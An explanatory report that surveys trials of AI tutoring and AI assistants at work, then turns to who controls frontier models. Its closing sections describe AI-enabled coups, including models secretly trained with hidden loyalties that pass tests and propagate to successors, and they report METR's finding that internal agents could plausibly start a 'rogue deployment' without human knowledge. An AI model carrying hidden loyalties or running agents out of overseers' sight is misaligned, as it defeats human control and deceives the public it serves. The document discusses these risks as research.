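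Bloom based the figure on experiments by two of his doctoral students, which lasted about three weeks and tested only the material just taught. Tutored pupils also had to pass a test on each unit before moving on, while ordinary classes moved on regardless. He reported that this rule raised scores by about one sigma even in a class of thirty, so the tutor's attention explained only part of the gain.

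Later research has not reproduced Bloom's two-sigma effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring in randomised trials at about 0.3 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average pupil to the 62nd percentile. A gain of 0.3 SD on a maths test does not imply a gain of 0.3 SD in IQ, which would be 4.5 points. Few school programmes do better than tutoring, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year. An AI tutor that matched a human one would be a big success, though its effect would be far smaller than the one Bloom reported.

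### Trials from 2026

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let teachers design AI tools for their own courses, mostly in statistics, data analysis and similar subjects. Teachers built practice tools, simulated people for students to interview, and coaches that questioned students about their reasoning. The researchers randomly assigned classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start at once or wait a term. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 SD averaged by class and 0.32 SD averaged by student. The true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to half an SD, and some of it may have come from the effort teachers put into redesigning their courses.

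Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Teachers planned maths lessons around Gemini's tutoring mode, and pupils worked in pairs on shared devices, with a target of 12 hours over eight weeks. Gemini (2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro) asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent. Maths scores were 0.26 standard deviations higher than with ordinary lessons. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm set the exams and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

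The effect was smaller in the longest trial. For two years, Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils who were behind in maths at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, daily remedial sessions used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which runs on OpenAI's models. Scores in those grades rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a pupil who took part for a full year gained 0.14 SD.

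In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers to emphasise the estimate of 0.14. That is a fair estimate for pupils who attend all year, but it measures the whole programme, and practice on Khan Academy without AI seems to produce gains of about the same size. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a companion experiment with more than 6,000 pupils in the same district. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and tried fewer questions, but got more of them right. Walker and colleagues report that a test a week later showed no overall gain in learning.

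The difference between countries may be partly due to the help pupils would get without AI. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone. In Tennessee, the comparison pupils were already in groups of about four to eight, and most of their schools used other maths software.

### Trials of older models

Several well-known results come from GPT-4 or weaker models, so they are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school English programme in Nigeria. Teachers guided pupils in using Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. English scores rose by 0.23 SD, and scores on a broader test that included digital skills by 0.31 SD. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports a trial in Ghana that gave pupils at five schools two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, and compared them with pupils at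 six other schools. Oreopoulos and Low give the gain as 0.36 SD.

Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, in random order. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skills, reports that students learned more from the AI in less time. The gain was about twice as large, but students were tested immediately afterwards. They were all at Harvard and used the tutor as part of the course, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a struggling pupil would use one at home.

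*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in which Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi tested human-supervised AI tutoring with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When a wrong answer revealed a misunderstanding, the platform opened a chat, so pupils did not have to ask for help. LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted the tutor's messages, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. These pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone, and did better on new topics.

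### Learning that lasts and performance that ends with access

A student who gets a better mark while using AI may have learned something, or may only have handed in the AI's work. Researchers can tell which by testing the student again without AI.

Bastani and colleagues tested AI tutoring with about 1,000 high school pupils in Türkiye, who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than pupils without AI, but then scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it. A tutoring version, which used hints from teachers and withheld answers, raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely removed the drop in exam scores. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly cautions against counting this as a learning gain. Pupils who used the tutoring version did not do measurably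 better on the exam than pupils who had practised without AI.

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Most who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them produced better essays on the day, but had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, so those who delegated the writing may have been less interested to begin with.

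Observational data suggest that delegating work to chatbots is causing some harm. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose study Walker and colleagues summarise, analysed 3.2 million interactions with a maths practice program. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the easily pasted problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. No trial has yet established whether gains from AI tutoring last for years.

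The difference also affects how much people depend on AI companies. Suppose a pupil scores 100 before ever using AI and 148 with a chatbot. If relying on the chatbot lowers her unaided score to 83, losing access would take 65 points off her score rather than 48, so she would have reason to pay about a third more to keep it. The percentages come from one short experiment by Bastani and colleagues, and the example only illustrates the mechanism. A company supplying such a tool could gain from its users' lost skills even if nobody there intended it.

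Dependence on a tool matters less when many firms sell interchangeable versions of it, as with calculators. But an AI supplier can change the price, the model or the terms of use, and a user who never learned the subject cannot easily tell when the answers get worse. A student who learns the subject from a good AI tutor keeps that knowledge even if the company closes.

### Whether weaker students gain more

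Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI widens or narrows educational inequality, but some of the trials they cover compared stronger and weaker students. In one, Lehmann and colleagues studied university students learning Python with ChatGPT. Two others gave AI to the teaching staff. Wang and colleagues tested Tutor CoPilot, which used GPT-4 to suggest how 900 human tutors could reply to their 1,800 pupils at schools in poor areas of the United States. Sungu and colleagues gave a GPT-4o assistant to secondary teachers in Türkiye.

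| Trial | How people used the AI | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Pupils in pairs, in lessons their teachers planned | Pupils already good at maths |
| Nigeria | Pupils after school, with a teacher's guidance | Girls, and pupils with better earlier results |
| Taipei | Pupils with problems matched to their level | Beginners and pupils at lower-tier schools |
| Tennessee | Pupils in remedial sessions | No clear difference |
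| Python with ChatGPT | University students, without restrictions | No gain overall, and beginners fell further behind |
| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutors, during lessons | Pupils of lower-rated and less experienced tutors |
| Teachers in Türkiye | Teachers, mainly to produce materials | No gain overall, and pupils of weaker teachers lost |

In Sierra Leone, pupils gained 0.195 standard deviations (SD) more from Gemini for each SD by which their starting score was higher. A pupil who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below would gain only 0.06 SD. The tutor could narrow the gap between Sierra Leone and countries with better schools while widening the gap between pupils in Sierra Leone's classrooms. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held weaker pupils back.

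That explanation fits several rows of the table. To get much from a chatbot, a student has to notice that she is confused, put it into words and understand the reply. Weaker students find all of this harder. In Taipei, the software chose a suitable problem for them, which is one of the hardest decisions. With so few trials, though, the pattern could easily change.

Tutor CoPilot raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic by 4 percentage points on average, and by 9 points among pupils of lower-rated tutors. It seems to have given tutors some of a good tutor's knowledge when a pupil made a mistake. The teachers in Türkiye mostly accepted the AI's materials with few changes, and their pupils became less motivated. Giving AI to weaker staff may help their pupils only if the staff keep thinking about the lesson.

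### Why many pupils do not use the tutor

In Tennessee, 96 percent of pupils with access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, tried it at least once. But the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in just 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were a word or two long, or clicks on suggested prompts. About one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils wrote no more than before. Sal Khan, the organization's founder, told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students.

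Younger children used AI tutors even less. *Access is Not Enough* describes two trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the pupils left to use it on their own never did, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. Their schools had expected two half-hour sessions a week, according to LA School Report. Use was much higher where teachers built lessons around the tool. In Sierra Leone, where they did so, 69 percent of pupils reached the 12-hour target. At the universities, by contrast, about half the instructors Li and colleagues interviewed said use was uneven.

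Supervising pupils' use of a tutoring program can improve learning more than making the program more capable. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) helped schools in India protect and supervise weekly time on Khan Academy. Practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, with gains among both strong and weak pupils.

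Price explains little of this, since the Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil a year and the pupils paid nothing. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that advantaged families use a disproportionate share of optional educational help, and that the best results in studies of learning software often come from a small minority of heavy users. Offering everyone a free tutor could therefore widen the gap between pupils, though using the same tutor in compulsory lessons might not.

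### School bans and private tutoring

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted pupils' use of AI for a year. New York City banned it through eighth grade, affecting nearly 600,000 pupils, two thirds of its enrolment (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Education Week, 2026). High school pupils can still use a few approved tools. They will also get classes on AI twice a year, and teachers may use AI to plan lessons (*NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*, ABC News, 2026). Los Angeles barred all of its estimated 378,000 pupils from using generative AI on district devices.

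America's two largest school districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in 2022 but had moved towards allowing it by the following summer. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, expects more resistance this time if the districts try to lift their AI moratoriums, because parents and teachers have organised in favour of restrictions.

If AI tutoring tools were banned, richer families could go on buying human tutoring while everyone else lost a cheap substitute. The trials suggest that a one-year ban would do limited damage. If good human tutoring adds 0.3 SD and a tool like Khanmigo adds 0.07, a ban would widen the gap between a pupil with a paid tutor and one without from 0.23 to 0.30 SD, so most of the gap exists even with the tool. A district that wanted to close the gap would do more by paying for human tutors than by providing the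 tool, if it could find the money and the staff.

A ban on school devices also does not stop students from using AI for homework. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 54 percent of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. At home, most will have an ordinary chatbot and nobody to supervise them. A richer child is more likely to have a paid tutor, or a parent with time to check whether the chatbot is explaining the algebra or just doing it. Bans can therefore remove supervised use, which has the best evidence behind it, while leaving the kind of use that did harm in Türkiye.

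On the other hand, a pupil whose only computer belongs to the school may stop using AI altogether. If she had been using it to avoid thinking, she could learn more under the ban than a classmate with a laptop at home. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in New York or Los Angeles. A permanent ban would be harder to defend than a one-year pause, because AI tutors are improving quickly and private schools could adopt the good ones.

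### What schooling is worth if AI does the work later

A pupil who was 12 in 2026 might finish university in 2036. If AI can do nearly all paid work without direction by then, employers will not pay extra for her maths. She may not be much use supervising AI either, because knowing school algebra better does not enable anyone to check work that experts struggle to follow. On this view, AI tutoring better prepares people for jobs that are about to disappear, and exam results only determine who gets the few places left.

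One reason to expect a return from these programmes is that they are cheap. If one SD in maths adds 10 percent to later pay, which is roughly in line with economists' estimates, a gain of 0.07 SD would be worth $280 a year on a salary of $40,000. A $15 programme would then pay for itself after about three weeks of work. That assumes the gain lasts until the pupil has a job, but the programme would still be a reasonable bet, even for a government that thought AI would very likely take most jobs by 2036.

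Education may also become more valuable while AI still needs people to direct it. In an experiment by Anand and Idan, which Walker and colleagues include, the university students who learned most from ChatGPT were better at questioning it and checking its answers. Chen and colleagues found that beginners who had ChatGPT write a complete program often could not explain how it worked. People who don't understand a program will struggle to notice when it does the wrong thing.

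Schooling would still be useful outside work, as would the IQ points gained from iodised salt. People who can spot a chatbot's mistakes are harder to mislead, which matters more if a few companies supply most of the answers.

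## AI assistants at work: levelling within jobs and gaps between countries

An AI tutor may take years to affect what someone earns, but an AI assistant can change an employee's output within weeks. In several experiments, these assistants helped weaker workers most. The benefits of earlier technologies were shared less equally, both between countries and between workers in the same country.

### How earlier technologies spread

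Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies, from mechanical spindles to the internet, in 139 countries. For each technology, they plotted how much of it a country used over time, relative to the size of its economy. The curves have a similar shape everywhere. A curve lies further to the right if the technology arrived later, and the size of the shift is the country's adoption lag. A lower curve indicates a lower intensity of use, meaning that people still use little of the technology after its early growth.

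Comin and Mestieri can estimate the lag from the bend in the curve, even where nobody recorded when the technology arrived. In their model, use depends partly on the logarithm of the years since arrival, which rises by 0.095 between years 10 and 11 but by only 0.020 between years 50 and 51. Growth that is slowing quickly therefore suggests a recent arrival. Intensity is the difference that remains after they allow for the lag, national income and general trends.

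Their fitted trends imply these figures for technologies invented in three different years:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

The difference in lags fell from about four decades to three or four years. Mobile phones and the internet, for example, reached rich and poor countries at almost the same time (Comin 2016). But the difference in intensity grew. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the way technologies spread accounts for about three quarters of that increase, mostly through late arrival in the nineteenth century and low intensity in the twentieth.

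The evidence for the trend in lags is stronger than the evidence for the trend in intensity. Outside the West, a technology's year of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in how intensively countries used it. The figures might also reflect a single drop around 1860, though a steady decline fits them slightly better. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Still, their results are a good reason not to conclude much from a chatbot being available almost everywhere.

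### AI use by country

Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North (roughly, the rich countries) used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. Six months earlier, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 percent. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, while the Global North's rate stayed at about 1.75 times the Global South's.

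Those figures count a person who asked a chatbot one question the same as an engineer who uses AI all day. The Anthropic Economic Index comes closer to measuring intensity, because it compares each country's share of the use of Anthropic's Claude models with its share of working-age people. In September 2025, Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of working-age people, and Nigeria's was about 0.2 times. Across countries, 1 percent more income per person was associated with about 0.7 percent more use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times another's income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person.

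The gap might narrow, since OpenAI reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But fast growth is easier from a low base, and all three companies rely on data about their own products. A country where people prefer a Chinese model would score low in Anthropic's index even if everyone there used AI daily.

### Broadband in Norway

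New technology can also widen gaps within a rich country. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, studied a Norwegian public programme whose limited budget meant that broadband reached municipalities at different times between 2001 and 2007. They compared how wages and employment changed as broadband reached each place. This comparison would be misleading if wages were already going to grow faster in the places that got broadband early, but the researchers found no sign of this in earlier trends. More urban areas tended to get broadband earlier until 2002, but leaving out the biggest cities did not change the main results.

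By 2007, broadband had raised the hourly wages of people with degrees by 1.8 percent. It seems to have lowered everyone else's by 0.6 percent, although that estimate could be due to chance. The loss was clearer among people who had not finished high school, whose wages fell by about 1.1 percent where broadband was available to everyone. Akerman and colleagues think that broadband helped graduates with abstract work such as problem solving and replaced other workers in routine tasks.

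Generative AI could have a different effect because it can do some of the abstract work itself. A support worker who doesn't know how to calm an angry customer can now get a suggested reply, which faster internet alone never provided.

### Experiments with AI assistants

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), the best-known study of AI assistants in the workplace, followed 5,172 customer support staff at a large software firm as it gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which staff could edit or ignore. On average, staff resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced staff resolved 30 percent more, and staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with over six months' experience who didn't. The best staff became slightly faster, but the quality of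 their chats fell a little.

Some of the gain came from learning. When the assistant went offline unexpectedly, staff who had used it still did better than they had before getting it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely.

Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern in writing. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, their work was 18 percent better, and the differences between workers shrank.

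Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing a new shoe for a neglected market, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and scored higher. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, puts the improvement at 43 percent for consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task and 17 percent for those in the top half. Part of that difference is probably luck, because someone who scored badly on the first task after a poor night's sleep would tend to improve on the second even without AI.

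The consultants also did a task that Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed to mislead GPT-4. It involved advising a company on which of its brands could grow most, using a spreadsheet and some interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5 percent of the consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6 percent of those given GPT-4 and 60 percent of those given both GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

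In Kenya, AI advice widened the gap between stronger and weaker small businesses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small business owners and gave a randomly chosen group an assistant that ran on GPT-4. The final journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But the assistant made owners who had been doing badly do nearly 10 percent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed.

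The models used in these experiments are now well out of date. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of customer support, also tested an assistant from 2023. The Chinese company Alibaba gave it to randomly chosen staff who handled returns and refunds. Those staff worked faster and customers rated them more highly, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

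At Alibaba, staff with low ratings gained most from the AI assistant, while the top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers who had to return. Staff there handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant, so they replied more slowly. The gap between staff therefore narrowed partly because good workers did worse.

AI can also narrow performance gaps between people with different levels of education. Lichtinger describes a 2026 experiment by Cruces and colleagues in which adults with different amounts of schooling worked on the same business problem. AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between those who had stopped at high school and those who had gone further.

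### Why weaker workers gain in some jobs and lose in others

The support staff could improve by copying the assistant's suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled staff began to write more like the best ones, and that people who followed the suggestions closely gained more. If most suggestions are good, a beginner can benefit from them without knowing why. The best staff gain little because the assistant mostly tells them what they already know.

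A shopkeeper can't follow every suggestion, because each one takes money or time. Suppose an assistant gives two shopkeepers the same ten ideas, and each can try only five. Five of the ideas would each raise profits by 4 percent, and the other five would each lower them by 4 percent. One shopkeeper picks four good ideas and one bad one, and gains about 12 percent. The other picks two good ones and three bad ones, and loses about 4 percent. The same advice has widened the gap between them, even though both have free access to it.

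So advice tends to narrow gaps when people can safely copy it and to widen them when people have to judge which advice to follow. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) likewise concludes that gains depend partly on users' expertise and their ability to evaluate the AI's output. Expertise is not always enough, though. The consultants were experts in their field and still trusted a plausible wrong answer.

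Good judgement doesn't guarantee a gain from AI either, since checking takes time. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares two sets of trials with programmers. Among 4,867 developers at three large companies, those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. But 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19 percent longer with early-2025 tools, though they had expected to be at least 20 percent faster.

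As models improve, people can safely copy more of the output. A current model might well notice the crucial details in the consultants' interview notes, in which case even the weakest consultant would get the right answer. That should help weaker workers. But people also give better models bigger jobs, and a week of work is much harder to check than a single email.

### Agents that do whole tasks

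An AI agent carries out a task instead of suggesting what to do. Codex, OpenAI's agent for software and office work, can read files, run commands and edit documents while its user does something else. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed how people use it. All of them work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors. They found that users were quickly giving it more ambitious work. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual users asked for something that would take an experienced person at least eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did. (An AI model estimated the hours.)

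Use of agents is far less equal than access to them. The table compares agent use in June 2026 among people with personal accounts, people at organisations that buy OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's own staff.

| | Personal accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT and Codex users who had used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text that AI produced for them | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
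| Share of Codex users who ran several agents at once during a week | 36% | 33% | 89% |

There are also large differences within OpenAI. The median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile had it working for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running day and night. These figures measure activity, not results. The median OpenAI researcher got more than 50 times as much text from AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, but their discoveries presumably did not increase as much.

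OpenAI's staff have advantages that most workers lack. They know the models well, share tips, receive training and have no limit on how much they use. Some may also have access to models that the public cannot get. Elsewhere, workers or their employers have to pay for what they use. At a hypothetical $2 an hour, 71 hours of agent work a day would cost $142. A technology company would readily spend that on a good engineer, but most Kenyan shopkeepers could not come close to affording it. How much people gain from agents therefore depends on their money as well as their judgement, which also matters for business advice.

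The gap can close quickly when an employer promotes adoption. Lawyers and recruiters at OpenAI barely used Codex in January 2026. After training sessions and a company-wide push, Codex produced about 20 percent of their AI-generated text in early April and 75 percent within another month. For the average user in a legal role at client organisations, the share was still 1.9 percent.

Johnston and colleagues compare this to the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory floor. Trying a new way of working in an office costs much less than rebuilding a factory, so agents should spread faster. Even so, companies and countries with skilled managers and money to experiment will probably learn first, which is one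 way differences in intensity of use could persist after everyone has access.

There is less evidence on how agents affect strong and weak workers. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a trial in which industrial developers spent two days on programming tasks. The agent did not help them finish more tasks, work faster or write programs that worked better. It did worst on the tasks most like the ones a language model had handled well in the researchers' earlier tests. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major cause of these results, and the quality of the code they wrote with the agent improved relative to their unaided code between the first day and the second. Developers with more practice might have got a different result.

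### From assistance to replacement

Lichtinger warns against treating these experiments as evidence that AI will reduce inequality overall. The experiments give everyone the same task, but in a real law firm a junior associate drafts memos while a partner looks after clients, and AI is better at drafting memos than at looking after clients. They also cannot measure what happens when a firm decides not to hire the junior. In research with Hosseini, Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed.

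Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had no data on wages or total hiring, are similarly careful. They point out that a firm whose beginners become more productive might hire more of them or might develop AI that replaces them. The assistant also captures the habits of the best staff, so the firm can keep using those habits after the staff leave and has less reason to pay extra for experience.

Pay can become more equal while workers as a group get a smaller share of what a firm earns. Suppose a support centre earns $10 for each case after all costs except pay and AI. It has five new employees, who each resolve 10 cases and earn $60 a day, and five experienced ones, who each resolve 20 and earn $120. An assistant then brings the new employees up to 20 cases a day, and the firm pays everyone $100. Later, AI agents resolve the cases themselves, and the firm keeps two people to supervise them.

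| | No AI | Assistant | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Cases a day | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Earnings before pay and AI | $1,500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Pay per person | $60 or $120 | $100 | $100 |
| Total pay | $900 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Left for the firm's owners and the AI supplier | $600 | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Workers' share | 60% | 50% | 10% |

The assistant raises the workers' total pay by $100, although the experienced workers each lose $20. The workers' combined share still falls, because the owners and the AI supplier gain more. Once agents take over, the remaining staff are still paid equally, so a study of only those staff would find no inequality. It would miss the eight people who lost their jobs and the $1,800 a day that now goes to the owners and the supplier.

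Competition might soften this result by forcing the firm to cut its prices, so that customers got some of the money. Lower prices might also bring in more cases. But each supervisor now handles 100 cases a day, so to employ ten people again the centre would need 1,000 a day, five times as many as before.

The Norwegian broadband study suggests that owners can keep much of the gain even when workers keep their jobs. In the short run, only about 20 percent of the rise in skilled workers' productivity went to their wages. Akerman and colleagues note that this might be temporary, since firms may eventually have to raise wages to get the workers they need, or might last if competition for workers is weak. Firms that can use AI agents in place of workers have even less reason to raise wages.

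AI could also reduce inequality by making protected professions easier to enter. If a nurse with an AI model can do some of a doctor's work, more people will compete for that work and doctors' pay may fall. Lichtinger and Hosseini's model includes both this effect and the productivity gains, which tend to widen pay gaps, and either could be stronger. Lower pay for doctors would narrow the gap between workers, but it would not necessarily give nurses more power, and the savings may go to the hospital's owners.

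The workers also lose bargaining power. If all ten employees who use the assistant go on strike, the centre closes. If the two supervisors strike after the agents take over, most cases may still get resolved, at least for a while, and two people are much easier to replace than ten.

For a poorer country, the owners and the AI supplier may both be abroad. Suppose the support centre is in Nairobi and serves an American company. With the assistant, $1,000 a day goes to people who live, spend and pay tax in Kenya. With agents, that falls to $200, and the American company may decide to run the agents in the United States and close the centre. The agents would then have widened the gap between Kenya and the United States, even though the assistant had narrowed the gap between Kenyan beginners and their experienced colleagues.

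## Who gets the strongest AI models

OpenAI's staff run far more AI agents than its customers do, and some may have models that the public cannot buy. A frontier model counts as cognitive enhancement under the broad definition, which includes outside equipment. It affects who holds power more directly than any pill or implant, because enough copies of it could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

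### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the most direct route. A coup has always needed soldiers to take the government buildings, officials to keep working and engineers to keep the power on, and it fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs would make their refusal matter less. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, also explains this route in a long podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

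One danger is AI that obeys whoever controls it. A head of state could replace officials with systems that follow any order, and replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd with drones that will fire unless their software prevents it.

AI could also have hidden loyalties. Somebody at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve one person's interests while behaving normally in tests. An army that bought the model would not know whom it served. Because AI now helps build new AI, the model might pass the loyalty on to its successors, even after the person who planted it had left the company.

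If the leaders of one company or government agency had exclusive access to a model far ahead of everyone else's, they could run many copies of it to plan strategy, break into computers, write propaganda and design weapons. They could do this without tampering with the model, and their opponents would have to respond with weaker ones.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. This is a good reply to the objection that software cannot occupy a parliament, but it applies to the future, because the plotters would still need weapons that somebody had already put under AI control.

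Competition is a better defence. If several companies have similar models, the government and the public can use one company's model to detect and resist a plot at another. Competition does much less to stop a president from seizing power, because a president needs only one company willing to supply obedient AI.

People plotting a coup would also have to trust the AI. They would be removing the same people who could stop the AI, so a coup by humans might end with AI in control. That risk ought to deter careful plotters, but careless ones might go ahead anyway, which would be worse for everybody.

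### How people could lose power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without any plot or sudden leap in AI. Companies would replace workers because AI is cheaper. Governments would then depend less on taxes from wages, and AI would produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what people want. Each change would make the others easier. For example, companies that earn more from AI could spend more on lobbying against rules that would slow it down.

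Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20 percent from taxes on company profits. If everyone goes on strike for a month, the government loses at least 80 percent of that month's revenue. Once AI does most of the work and taxes on wages supply only 20 percent of revenue, the same strike costs the government 20 percent of that month's revenue, and most services keep running.

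This process might not leave any small group in charge. Owners and ministers could hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with faster rivals who did the same, until nobody could easily take those decisions back.

Critics can reply that a slow process gives voters time to notice and change the law. Kulveit and colleagues think doing so would take substantial effort, including international coordination, because a country that kept people involved in every decision might fall behind one that did not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a collapse in investment could interrupt that progress, but people could go on losing influence for years afterward because companies have not finished putting today's models to use.

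In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. Rulers who live off oil exports have less need for educated taxpayers, so they have less reason to build schools or listen to the public. If AI becomes the main source of income, powerful states and companies may have as little reason to invest in people.

Norway is the usual counterexample, because it found oil and still has good schools and a strong democracy. However, it was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needed teachers, nurses and engineers afterwards. AI that could do all of those jobs would be a harder test. Pensioners may be a better counterexample, since rich countries spend heavily on people who no longer work. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the people who pay for their pensions expect to grow old too.

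AI also differs from oil because anyone can copy a published model. If many firms sell similar models, competition should push prices down and pass much of the benefit to customers. As in Korinek and Stiglitz's argument, the profits would then go to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as chips.

Drago and Laine want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. They acknowledge that spreading powerful AI also helps people who want to do harm, and that fear of this harm gives governments a reason to centralise control.

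### Models the public could not use in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organisations instead of the public. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while only selected users could run the model.

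AI companies also use models that they have not released to anyone. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

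Some of this internal work goes into building better models. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how much of the work AI did. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent.

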